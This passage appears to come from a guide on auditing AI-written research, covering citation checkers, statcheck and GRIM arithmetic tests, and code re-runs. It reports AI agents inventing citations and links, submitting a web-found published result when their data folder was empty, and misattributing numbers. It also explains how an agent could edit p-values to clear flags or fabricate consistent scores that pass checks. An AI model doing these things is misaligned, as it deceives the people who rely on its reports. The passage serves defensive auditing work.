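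The number can also be wrong at its source. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), published in November, tested this on CrossAudit, which appears to be Dong's own system. CrossAudit combines deterministic checks with an AI auditor from a different company than the model that wrote the work. Dong fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance, which reduces the room for picking favourable results, but nobody independent has repeated the test.

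Dong started with 74 programs that had passed scientists' tests on a benchmark of research coding problems. Dong packaged each program with its inputs, a run log, a results file and a one-paragraph report whose numbers had source tags, then made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the files disagreed with one another, for example because the report swapped two digits or the results came from a different test case. In the other 25, Dong multiplied the result by 1,000 or changed it by 5%, and wrote the same wrong value into the log, the results file and the report.

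| Checker | Inconsistent copies flagged (of 49) | Consistently wrong copies flagged (of 25) | Clean packages flagged (of 74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-to-source check | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| AI auditor, four readings | 49 | 23 | 12 |

The number-to-source check flagged every inconsistent copy but none of the consistently wrong ones, because every number in those matched its source. The AI auditor flagged 49 inconsistent copies, which is less impressive than it looks because its prompt included that check's findings. Its 23 flags on the consistently wrong copies are more interesting. It usually caught these errors by calculating the answer from the code and inputs. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, but the reported value was 1,000. Of the 23 flags, 21 were sound and two relied on wrong calculations.

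In Dong's study, 12 of 74 supposedly clean packages were flagged, but 8 of those flags identified real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Some reports named a particular file as the source of the program's inputs, when the inputs were written into the program call. Others labelled a result as having no unit although the program's documentation gave one. Counting only the four mistaken flags lowers the false-alarm rate from 16% to about 6%. Language models also made these judgments about the flags, and no person checked them. Still, anyone who measures an AI auditor should read its flags on supposedly clean items before counting them as errors.

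Rerunning the programs and comparing the output with the reports caught 70 of the 74 faulty copies. It missed the other four, again because of the comparison's fixed tolerance. The correct results were so close to zero that the altered values fell within that margin.

For most research, re-running the code will find consistent errors more dependably than asking a model to work out the answer. Dong's packages were small enough for the auditor to recompute a result by reading, but no person or model could work out from the code alone that an image classifier should score 91.4% after 20 passes over its training data.

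## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claim

Citations need different checks from results because the evidence for them lies outside the project's own files. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, describes an AI agent that answered a question about the safety of mRNA vaccines. The agent wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% and cited a paper by its number in PubMed, a large database of biomedical research. The number belonged to a real paper, but that paper was an eye study with no mention of vaccines. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent had named the correct trial in its text.

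An auditor has to check that a cited source exists, that the reference gives its details correctly, and that the source supports the sentence citing it. Database searches can settle most questions about the first two, but a person or an AI model has to read the source to judge whether it supports the sentence.

### Finding the source

A typical check of one reference has five steps:

1. Split the reference into title, authors, venue, year and any identifier, such as a DOI or arXiv number.
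2. Look up the identifier.
3. If there is no identifier or the lookup fails, search for the title in several databases. Crossref holds the records that publishers deposit when they register DOIs, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar index scholarly work more broadly, and arXiv covers its own preprints.
4. Compare the record with the reference, field by field.
5. If nothing matches, search the web, then pass the reference to a person.

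The automatic steps closely follow DeepSciVerify, a checker that Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSciVerify*, built to test citations in AI-generated reports.

A working identifier may belong to another paper, so the comparison in step 4 is still necessary. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a test of bibliography entries across 931 papers in which the DOI was consistently the least accurate field. A plausible title is also weak evidence. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common sign of an invented reference was an author list that matched no actual publication.

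Many references almost match a record, and checkers differ in how they treat them. The table compares the rules in *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *CiteCheck* (2026).

| Difference from the database record | CiteAudit | CiteCheck |
|---|---|---|
| "et al." in place of the full author list | Real | Exact match |
| Year of the preprint, one year before publication | Real | Minor error |
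| One important word of the title changed | Fake | Minor error |
| Entirely different authors | Fake | Major error |

An error rate therefore means little unless readers know the rule for what counts as an error. CiteAudit also has only two verdicts, so it counts any source it cannot find as fake. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises this kind of scheme for having no category for unresolved cases.

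A search can fail for many reasons even when the cited source exists. Software often misreads references in PDF files, for example by running the title into the journal name. A blog post, dataset or software manual may have no fixed title. A book can have several editions with different years, and a database may list a chapter only under the book's title. Databases also miss many non-English journals and news articles. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, searched Semantic Scholar for 904 references that it had not managed to link to a publication and found no title match for 239. It counted a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches also failed and some of the reference's details were demonstrably false.

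### How well reference checkers work

CiteAudit is also the name of a benchmark with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fakes. Shi and colleagues made 2,500 of the fakes by editing real references, giving 1,000 a false title, 1,000 false authors, and 500 a false venue, year or identifier. The other 467 are errors they found in actual manuscripts and confirmed by hand. They used the benchmark to test their own checker, several general language models and GPTZero, a commercial tool.

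| Checker | Edited set: recall | Edited set: false-alarm rate | Real-world set: recall | Real-world set: false-alarm rate | Real-world set: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% | 21% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% | 20% |

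GPTZero caught 72% of both the edited fakes and the natural ones, so Shi and colleagues argue that the two are similar. But checkers handled the genuine references in the two sets very differently. In the table, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 genuine references in the edited set and almost half of the 2,889 in the real-world set. Those in the edited set came from clean bibliography files, while those in manuscripts are messier, so a checker that does well on clean references may be unusable on a real paper.

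CiteAudit's own checker did much better than the general models, mainly because it has to search the web and scholarly databases before giving a verdict. The general models did not reliably search even when instructed to. The checker's developers also built the benchmark, so the result still needs independent confirmation.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports a small outside test of five other tools on 104 hand-verified references, 33 of them faulty. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms, at 20, but missed 15 faulty references. All five tools are useful for deciding which references to look at first, but none is accurate enough to reject a paper automatically.

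### Estimating invented references across millions of papers

Researchers can still estimate how many references are invented overall when verdicts on single references are this unreliable. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and PubMed Central (published biomedical papers).

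A search for each title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were probably not academic works, leaving 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again more carefully reduced this to 1.54%, and a search of Google Scholar resolved some of the rest.

The share of references that failed to match was fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Zhao, Wang and colleagues treated that earlier share as their method's normal error rate and counted only the increase above it as invented. By August 2025, the increase was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

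The method depends on normal errors staying as common as before. If authors also began to cite more web pages or very recent work, some of the increase would not come from invented references. The method also misses any fake reference that uses a real title. It accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even when there is no record of the work itself, so an invented reference can pass if other authors have copied it. CiteAudit's rules do not accept such citations as evidence.

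Counts of fabricated references depend heavily on the method. Another audit, published in The Lancet and summarised by Badalova and Mayr, found 4,046 in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. The Lancet audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, and counted one as fabricated only if the identifier led to a different work and the title could not be found anywhere. This makes it better evidence about individual references, but it misses every fake without an identifier. Both audits found a steep rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) also found one in computational linguistics, where the number of conference papers with invented references went from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

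These low rates make individual flags less trustworthy. If 0.39% of references were fake, roughly 14 of every 15 flags from a checker with CiteAudit's real-world recall and false-alarm rate would be false alarms. Some of those flags would still reveal a wrong year or a missing author, but an auditor should search for a source by hand before accusing anyone of inventing it.

### Why retrieval prevents invention but not misuse

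Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, checked 17,443 citations that four language models produced without search tools. Even for the best model, under the most favourable instructions, they could confirm the existence of only 47.5% of the citations. Many of the others were unresolved, and a check of 100 citations suggested that a substantial share of the unresolved ones were fabricated.

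Retrieval, which means searching a database and working from the results, prevents most made-up references. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a model plans six to ten searches, and ordinary code runs them on Semantic Scholar, ranks the results by citation count, and copies the bibliography entries from the database. The research agent never writes a reference itself. The references are therefore real and probably well known, but they may not support the sentences that cite them.

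Jeong measured both kinds of error in agents that answered open biomedical questions using ten research databases. Of 4,863 citations, only 0.7% failed to lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim, as judged by a language model. The estimate was 10.6% using a model from another company. Medical experts have not yet checked either estimate, but by both, citing a real paper that did not support the claim was far more common than citing an invented one.

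*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) compared the same model with and without retrieval. The model had to report the magnetic order of 18 materials (how their atoms' magnetic moments line up) and cite papers as evidence. Without retrieval, it cited titles that led to no indexed paper for a quarter of the magnetic orders that could be checked. When it cited a real paper with an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time. With a full agent that searched for and read papers, this fell to 7%. Retrieval therefore also reduces the misuse of real papers, but much less completely than it reduces citations to papers that can't be found.

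One reason a cited source may not support a claim is how search tools choose their results. Many convert texts into lists of numbers and return those closest to the query. Rasheed and colleagues point out that this finds papers on the same topic whether or not they agree with the claim. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" will return a study that found no effect, because it uses nearly all the same words. Rasheed and colleagues also mention ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

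Even with retrieval, a model can invent references if it is free to type them afterwards. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web links from ten systems that could search the web, including two deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. If a link was dead, the researchers looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They classed the link as stale if they found a copy and as invented if they didn't.

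Between 3% and 13% of links were invented, depending on the system. Of the two deep research agents, Google's invented 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's 3.5%. These are 2025 systems, so current rates may differ. Rao and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, and a real page missing from it would count as invented.

Three models then received a tool that checks links and a chance to correct their answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed. A stricter solution is to let an agent cite only pages it has opened. An auditor with a full trace can check this by comparing the cited links with the pages the agent opened.

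### Judging whether a source supports a sentence

A well-known hard case is a letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1980. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they reported only four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding before verifying* that later papers widely cited the letter as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction.

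Suppose an agent's paper contains the sentence "Because opioids taken for months rarely cause addiction [12], we recommend them for chronic back pain," and reference 12 is the letter. A check based on the method of He and colleagues would go as follows.

1. **Extract the claim.** The recommendation is the agent's own, so the letter does not have to support it. The claim becomes "The study reports that opioids taken for months rarely cause addiction."
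2. **Find the passage.** A language model picks up to ten relevant sentences from the full text. Ordinary code then matches each to a sentence in the source, in case the model has changed the wording. Here the passage is the count of four cases.
3. **Judge the claim against the passage.** Both say that addiction is rare. But the letter is about patients in hospital and gives no results for months of use, so the claim goes further than its source.

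Extracting the cited claim is harder when a sentence has several citations or mixes a source's findings with the author's own. Ordinary code can pair each citation with its sentence, as in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), but someone or something still has to decide which part of the sentence the source should support.

He and colleagues use six labels. The examples below are invented sentences that cite the letter.

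| Label | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Documented addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics who had no history of addiction | None |
| Partially supported | Addiction is rare in anyone who takes opioids | Minor |
| Contradicted | Addiction was common among these hospital patients | Major |
| Misreported | There were 40 documented cases among these patients | Major |
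| Peripheral | Opioids relieve back pain | Major |
| Unrelated | Statins lower cholesterol | Major |

The sentence about months of use is probably "partially supported", since that label covers claims that extend a result beyond its scope. A stricter reader could choose "peripheral" because the letter never discusses long-term use, and the error would then count as major rather than minor. The severity grades measure only how far a sentence departs from its source, so an exaggeration graded as minor can still mislead a doctor about a serious risk.

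### How well people and models judge support

He and colleagues had three information science experts label 1,444 citations from published papers. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.75 with either the six labels or three broader ones (accurate, minor error, major error). Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance. A score of 0.75 is good for a task like this, but it means that trained people working from detailed guidelines still disagree about some citations. Partial support is a common cause. In a trial of the checker in *RefVerifier* (2026), one of 11 participants would have marked about a third of the checker's partial-support cases as fully supported.

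He and colleagues then tested 18 automatic classifiers on 144 of the citations. They averaged the F1 scores for the three broader labels so that a checker could not score well by calling everything accurate. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the best fully automatic results, at 0.69. GPT-5-mini may have had a small advantage in that version because it also prepared the claims and passages. When people prepared them instead, GPT-5-mini scored 0.75.

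Scores are higher on SCitance, a benchmark that Sadeghi and colleagues used. Each source in it supports a claim, contradicts it or gives too little information to tell. Their best system labelled about 87% of the test items correctly, against 82% for the best model that read only abstracts. The test had 91 items, so the improvement amounts to about four citations. A language model made the contradictions by negating real sentences, and a reversed claim is usually easier to spot than an exaggerated one.

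Models also differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. When Sadeghi and colleagues gave them only abstracts, GPT-5.4 labeled 33% of the claims that the source did support as having too little information. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and accepted 34% of the claims for which the abstract gave too little information.

These differences have a large effect on which citations get flagged. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three automatic judges on 300 citations. Each pair of judges gave the same verdict on at least 83% of them, mainly because all three considered most citations sound. Agreement on which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30. Roughly, if one judge flagged a citation, there was less than a one in three chance that another would too. A single judge's estimate of the overall misuse rate might be about right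 even though the citations it flags are mostly different from those another judge flags.

The way a study combines labels also changes its result. The judge in *InsightRAG* (2026) separates full from partial support, but the reported rate counts both as "supported", so it includes exaggerated claims that their sources only partly support. The rate also counts references that could not be verified as "unsupported", even when the claim is correct and the source is behind a paywall.

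### What abstract-only checks miss

Many checkers read only the abstract, which is free and short but leaves out most of a paper's details. A study by He and colleagues measured the effect of this with nine small classifiers they had trained for the task. The average score was 0.44 with the abstract and 0.55 with well-chosen passages from the full text, about the same as with passages chosen by people. Badly chosen passages did no better than the abstract. The best method for finding passages first rewrote the claim, as in the opioid example, and then had a language model look for evidence. It found 64% of the relevant sentences, while a conventional search using the original sentence found 38%.

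*Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) found a similar effect in papers about a slime mould. For claims whose evidence was missing from the abstract, adding the full text improved the search results 46.6% of the time and worsened them 8.0%. In one case, the correct paper moved from 54th place to first because the finding appeared only in the body of the article.

A good compromise is to start with the abstract and read further only when it doesn't settle the question. DeepSciVerify decided 67% of cases this way. But the full text isn't always available. Sadeghi and colleagues obtained it for 81% of 412 cited papers, and abstracts for 95%. RefVerifier sometimes retrieved only the free first pages of a paywalled paper and then reported that the source did not support the claim. The correct verdict then is "unverifiable", and someone with access to the paper should check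 the claim.

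## Checking reported statistics by arithmetic

Some errors can be found from the paper alone, without its code, data or sources. For example, a test statistic determines its p-value, and the average of 25 whole numbers can only take certain values. If reported numbers break a rule like this, either one of them is wrong or the paper misdescribes the study. The arithmetic can't show which, and numbers that pass these checks can still be false.

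### Recomputing p-values

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers often call a result significant when p is below .05. To get p, they first calculate a test statistic, such as t, which compares the size of an effect with the noise in the data. They then calculate p from t and the degrees of freedom, which depend mainly on the sample size, so anyone who has both numbers can recalculate p.

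statcheck, a free program in the language R, does this automatically. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the style of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one. Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 1.70, p = .04", where 28 is the degrees of freedom. The recalculated value is .10, so statcheck flags an inconsistency. It also marks this one as a decision error, because .04 is significant and .10 is not.

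The value of .10 comes from a two-sided test, which counts extreme results in both directions. A one-sided test counts only the direction that the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value to .05 if the effect is in that direction. statcheck treats tests as two-sided by default, but it accepts a one-sided value if the article contains "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" anywhere.

| Reported result | Article mentions a one-sided test | statcheck's verdict |
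|---|---|---|
| t(28) = 1.70, p = .10 | No | Consistent |
| t(28) = 1.70, p = .04 | No | Decision error |
| t(28) = 1.70, p = .04 | Yes | Decision error, since .04 is not .05 either |
| t(28) = 1.70, p = .05 | Yes | Consistent |
| t(28) = −1.70, p = .95, positive effect predicted | Yes | Flagged, although correct |

The last row shows a fault in statcheck. When an effect goes against the prediction, the correct one-sided p-value is 1 − .05 = .95, but *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, a section of the manual, acknowledges that the program can't recognise this.

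statcheck also allows for rounding. A result of t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05 looks wrong, because t = 2.0 gives .055. But the unrounded t could be as high as 2.05, which gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and were able to check 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. About half of those 16,695 articles had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a decision error. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision errors, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*. Decision errors were more common among results reported as significant, which could mean that authors are less likely to notice a mistake in their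 favour.

### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with an earlier manual check of 49 articles. The program extracted 67.5% of the results that people had extracted. It missed the others mostly because they were in tables or had an extra number, such as an effect size, between the test statistic and the p-value.

Statcheck also raised some false alarms. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values upwards to allow for the extra chances of a fluke, and statcheck doesn't take this into account. Of the 56 results it flagged in the comparison, 11 were p-values adjusted in this way, which the hand check had accepted.

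Schmidt (2016) argued in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that this flaw was serious. statcheck's developers replied with a second study, *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). It found that adjustments were more common than they had first estimated, but that these adjustments did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. It put statcheck's recall between 85.3% and 100% and its false-alarm rate between 0% and 4%, depending on the settings.

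*statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) reports that Schmidt calculated a recall of only 52% from the same evaluation. The two figures may be compatible if one covers only the results that statcheck can read and the other covers all results. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* reports that 648 of the 1,120 results in the validation set (58%) were extracted. If errors are equally common in the results that statcheck can't read, finding 85% to 100% of the errors in those it can read means finding 49% to 58% of all errors. An auditor can therefore take a flag fairly seriously, but should not treat an article without flags as checked.

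Böschen, who develops a competing extraction tool, tested statcheck on 187 short strings and found many more formats that it can't handle. Statcheck skips a result if a semicolon replaces the comma, or if the degrees of freedom are in square brackets. It can also mistake one statistic for another. For example, it reads "R2(12) = .3, p < .05", a measure of model fit, as a chi-square statistic and reports an error.

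Some journals now run statcheck before publication. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (Nuijten and Wicherts, 2024) compared two psychology journals that adopted statcheck with two similar journals that did not, before and after the change. Across more than 7,000 articles, inconsistencies and decision errors fell considerably faster at the journals using statcheck. The journals chose whether to adopt it, so other differences between them could explain part of the effect.

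Fewer inconsistencies don't necessarily mean sounder results, since an author can remove a flag by changing either the test statistic or the p-value. An AI agent could run statcheck on its own draft and edit p-values until the flags disappeared, without finding out which number was wrong.

### Means and standard deviations of whole numbers

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported mean is possible, using only the mean and the sample size. It works on whole-number data, such as ages in years or answers on a scale from 1 to 7, because the sum of the data must also be a whole number. If 25 people answered, a reported mean of 3.47 would require a sum of 86.75, which is impossible. The nearest possible sums, 86 and 87, give means of 3.44 and 3.48.

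In general, a mean m with d decimal places is possible for n answers only if some whole number S satisfies

|S/n − m| ≤ 0.5 × 10⁻ᵈ.

The test gets weaker as n grows, because the possible means move closer together. A mean that someone made up at random fails with a probability of about

1 − n/10ᵈ.

When the mean of whole-number answers is reported to two decimals, 75% of values are impossible with 25 answers and 10% with 90. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test cannot detect errors. If each person's score is itself an average of several questions, n is the number of people times the number of questions, so 25 people answering four questions each already reach that limit.

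Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the test in *The GRIM Test* and tried it on 260 recent psychology articles, of which only 71 reported suitable data. Of these 71, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several. An impossible mean can have an innocent cause, such as a question that some participants skipped. If only 19 of the 25 people answered, a mean of 3.47 is possible, because 66/19 rounds to it.

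Jordan Anaya extended the idea to standard deviations with a test called GRIMMER, for which Allard later devised a new algorithm. When answers are whole numbers, their squares are too, so only some standard deviations are possible for a given mean. For 25 answers with a mean of 3.48, the standard deviation can be 0.96 or 1.00, but nothing in between. Another method, SPRITE, searches for sets of answers that match the reported mean, standard deviation and sample size. A reader can see whether the data would have to look strange, for example with nearly everyone choosing one end of the scale.

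### Accuracy on a test set

A machine learning model's accuracy is a mean of whole numbers, with 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. On a test set of 200 items, one run can score 84.5% (169 correct) or 85.0% (170 correct), but not 84.7%. But papers often average several runs, which makes more values possible.

| What the paper reports | Predictions in total | Is 84.7% possible? |
|---|---|---|
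| One run on 200 items | 200 | No |
| Mean of three runs | 600 | Yes, with 508 correct |
| Mean of five runs | 1,000 | Yes, as is every value with one decimal |

An auditor has to know the number of runs before calling a score impossible. The test can't rule out any score once there are at least 1,000 predictions for percentages with one decimal, or 10,000 for percentages with two. It also doesn't apply if the benchmark gives partial credit.

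### Scores that depend on each other

Papers on classification often report several scores from the same predictions. For a model that sorts cases into positive and negative, all of these come from four counts, known together as the confusion matrix: correct positives, missed positives, correct negatives and false alarms. Sensitivity, which is another name for recall, is the share of actual positives that the model identifies. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it identifies. If π is the share of positives in the test set, then

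accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of positive and negative cases, so it must lie between them. A paper that reports a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.95 contains an error, whatever the test set was.

A stronger test is possible when the paper gives the number of positive and negative cases. A program tries every possible pair of counts for correct positives and correct negatives, and checks whether any pair gives all the reported scores after rounding. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give an example with 50 positives and 150 negatives. A sensitivity of 0.8400 means 42 correct positives and a specificity of 0.9400 means 141 correct negatives, so the accuracy must be 183/200, or 0.9150. A plausible-looking accuracy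 of 0.9133 would be impossible. Scores reported to more decimals rule out more pairs. In another of their examples, nine pairs fitted the scores at two decimals and only one fitted at four.

F1 is simpler to check because it follows directly from precision and recall. If precision is 0.80 and recall is 0.60, F1 must be 0.69 (2 × 0.48 / 1.40). But with several classes, a paper may average the F1 scores of each class, and this average usually differs from the F1 of the average precision and recall. Baygin and colleagues calculated two F1 scores from one confusion matrix, 0.890 by pooling all its counts and 0.707 by averaging across its three classes. An auditor should find out which method the paper used before flagging the number.

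If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, a paper can correctly report a gain of 4 percentage points, a relative gain of 5% (4/80), or a 20% reduction in errors (4/20). A checker should flag the claimed improvement only if it matches none of these. Rounding matters more when the numbers are small. A rise from 2.1 to 2.3 looks like a 9.5% gain, but the unrounded values could give anything from about 5% to 15%.

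Regression models, which predict quantities, have their own arithmetic constraints. For example, the root mean square error can never be smaller than the mean absolute error on the same predictions.

### Errors in published machine learning results

Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, applied such rules to 49 papers about predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. They could check 1,741 of the 2,456 results, and 262 of those (about 15%) were inconsistent. The remaining 715 results lacked the information needed for a check. Of the 49 papers, 16 had an inconsistent result and 7 used many significance tests without adjusting for the number of tests. One paper had both problems, so 22 had at least one.

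Some of the 262 may be false alarms, because DConfusion, the tool that Shepperd and colleagues used, doesn't account for averaging. Researchers often split a dataset into parts called folds, test on each one and report the average score. That average doesn't have to match any single confusion matrix. Fazekas and Kovács (2023) therefore built separate tests for pooled counts and for averages over folds in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. Their free package, mlscorecheck, covers 20 scores for pooled counts but only four for averages. They describe its findings as certain, but this holds only if the auditor has described the experiment correctly. When Baygin and colleagues entered correct averages over folds as scores from one pooled test set, the package reported an inconsistency.

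This kind of arithmetic can sometimes reveal how an experiment went wrong. Several research groups reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. Only 38 of the 300 cases in the dataset were positive, so some groups generated artificial positives that resembled the real ones. Artificial positives are acceptable in training data, but if they are generated before the data is split into folds, near-copies of the training cases end up in the test data, a form of data leakage.

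Another team had found this flaw by rebuilding the methods of 11 papers. Fazekas and Kovács reached the same conclusion about one of them from three reported scores. They tried all 918 ways of dividing the 300 real cases into five folds, and none could produce the scores. When they assumed 244 positives, the number reported in the paper after artificial cases were added, they found a division that could. This rules out a correct five-fold test on the original data, but it doesn't prove that the test data included artificial cases.

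In earlier work, they checked the scores reported in 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. Some researchers had scored only the round image of the eye, while others had also counted the black border, which makes up about 30% of the pixels and is easy to classify. About 30% of the reported scores were impossible under either method. Each of the rest was possible under only one, so researchers had often ranked algorithms by scores that were not comparable.

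### Extracting numbers with language models

Arithmetic tests work only on numbers that a program can find. Shepperd and colleagues note that APA style is uncommon in computer science, so statcheck will find little to check in most machine learning papers. Language models can read tables and varied wording, and Böschen considers them promising for extracting results, but not a replacement for a careful reader.

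*sciwrite-lint* (2026) uses a language model for the comparison as well. The model checks for percentages that don't add up to 100, totals that don't match their parts, sample sizes that change between sections, and numbers in the text that contradict a table. These checks cover far more than statcheck does, but the verdict depends on the model's judgment.

It is safer for the model to copy each number with the sentence or table cell it came from, and for ordinary code to do the arithmetic. The copied numbers still need checking, since extraction errors caused most of the false alarms in ScientistOne's numerical check.

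### Why invented and misplaced numbers pass

GRIM and statcheck are good at catching typos and carelessly invented numbers. But *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which presents a detector for fabricated tables, points out that they were not designed for papers that a language model can write in full, including the tables. An AI agent that can run code can easily make its invented numbers consistent with each other.

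Arithmetic checks cannot detect made-up data when the reported statistics are computed correctly from it. Suppose an agent never tests its classifier and makes up four counts for a test set of 50 positives and 150 negatives: 43 true positives, 7 false negatives, 144 true negatives and 6 false positives. Ordinary code then gives a sensitivity of 0.860, a specificity of 0.960, an accuracy of 0.935 and an F1 of 0.869. These scores will pass every test in this section, at any number of decimals, because they come from a possible confusion matrix. If the agent makes up a full set of measurements and analyses it with standard software, the means, standard deviations and p-values will also be consistent. Only a small share of the fabricated results in agent-written papers are mathematically impossible.

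Numbers from a real but faulty run also pass arithmetic checks. The AI Scientist's 100% accuracy on the task with flipped labels was arithmetically possible, even though the system had not used all the data it was given.

A paper can also report a number that exists in the experiment files but belongs somewhere else. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims from 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the numbers without proper support existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Such a number usually looks plausible beside the others in the paper. Searching all the files for the value doesn't help much either, because this check accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced numbers. In one paper, the result 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the closest match in wording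 was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a deterministic check that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same value in the result files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different values, and certifies the number only if the original value matches better than all of them. Of the 85 claims it certified, human annotators could trace 78 (92%) to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and the annotators could also trace most of the rest. An uncertified number therefore needs to be checked against the run it supposedly came from, but the lack of certification is not in itself evidence of an error.

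## Re-running the code and comparing results

When an auditor can't tell from the files whether a number is right, they can rerun the code and compare the results. This can show that the submitted code doesn't produce the headline score, even if that score is consistent with everything else in the paper. But old files, different software and random variation can create a false match or a false mismatch, so the auditor has to control the conditions of the rerun.

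### How to re-run an experiment

1. Read the code and list the numbers to check, with the command that should produce each one. Set the tolerance now, before seeing any results.
2. Rebuild the recorded software environment in a new container, an isolated system with its own copy of every program and library.
3. Copy in only the submitted code and data. Delete any saved results that the code is supposed to produce, and cut off internet access if the experiment doesn't need it.
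4. Run the code with the original seed, then with several new ones.
5. Compare each result with the number in the paper.
6. Record every departure from the original instructions, together with the running time, any error messages and the full output.

Much of this follows the "clean replay" that Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) use to grade AI agents in *PAPERBENCHX*. They restore only the agent's submitted package, run a single script without internet access, and give credit only for files that this run creates.

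Deleting old results matters because a script, or an AI agent running it, may read them instead of producing new ones. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found shortcuts like this in 20 tasks of a benchmark meant to test whether agents could re-run research code. Internet access creates a similar problem, because an auditing agent can look up the published results and end up comparing the paper with itself. One agent in their study found its data folder empty, searched the web for the original paper's results and submitted one of them.

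If the code is re-run with the same seed, software and hardware, most programs should give almost exactly the same number, so a clear difference suggests that the reported number came from other code or settings. Re-running it with new seeds shows how much the result depends on luck.

Most old code needs some repair before it runs, and the size of the repair affects what the result means. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tasks, a program crashed because its folder path was too long for the processes that load data in parallel. Several agents fixed this by changing one setting, which didn't alter the experiment. In another task, an agent couldn't install a library, so it rewrote the analysis with different preprocessing and got the wrong answer. Across all the runs the researchers classified, agents that repaired the original code succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that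 rewrote it. If a rewritten program gives a different result from the paper, the error may well be in the rewrite.

The auditor's own setup can also cause a mismatch. In one paper that Meng and colleagues audited, the code tuned its settings only if a certain environment variable was unset. The audit software had set that variable, so the code skipped the tuning and scored 22.34, compared with 26.26 in the original run.

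### Setting the tolerance

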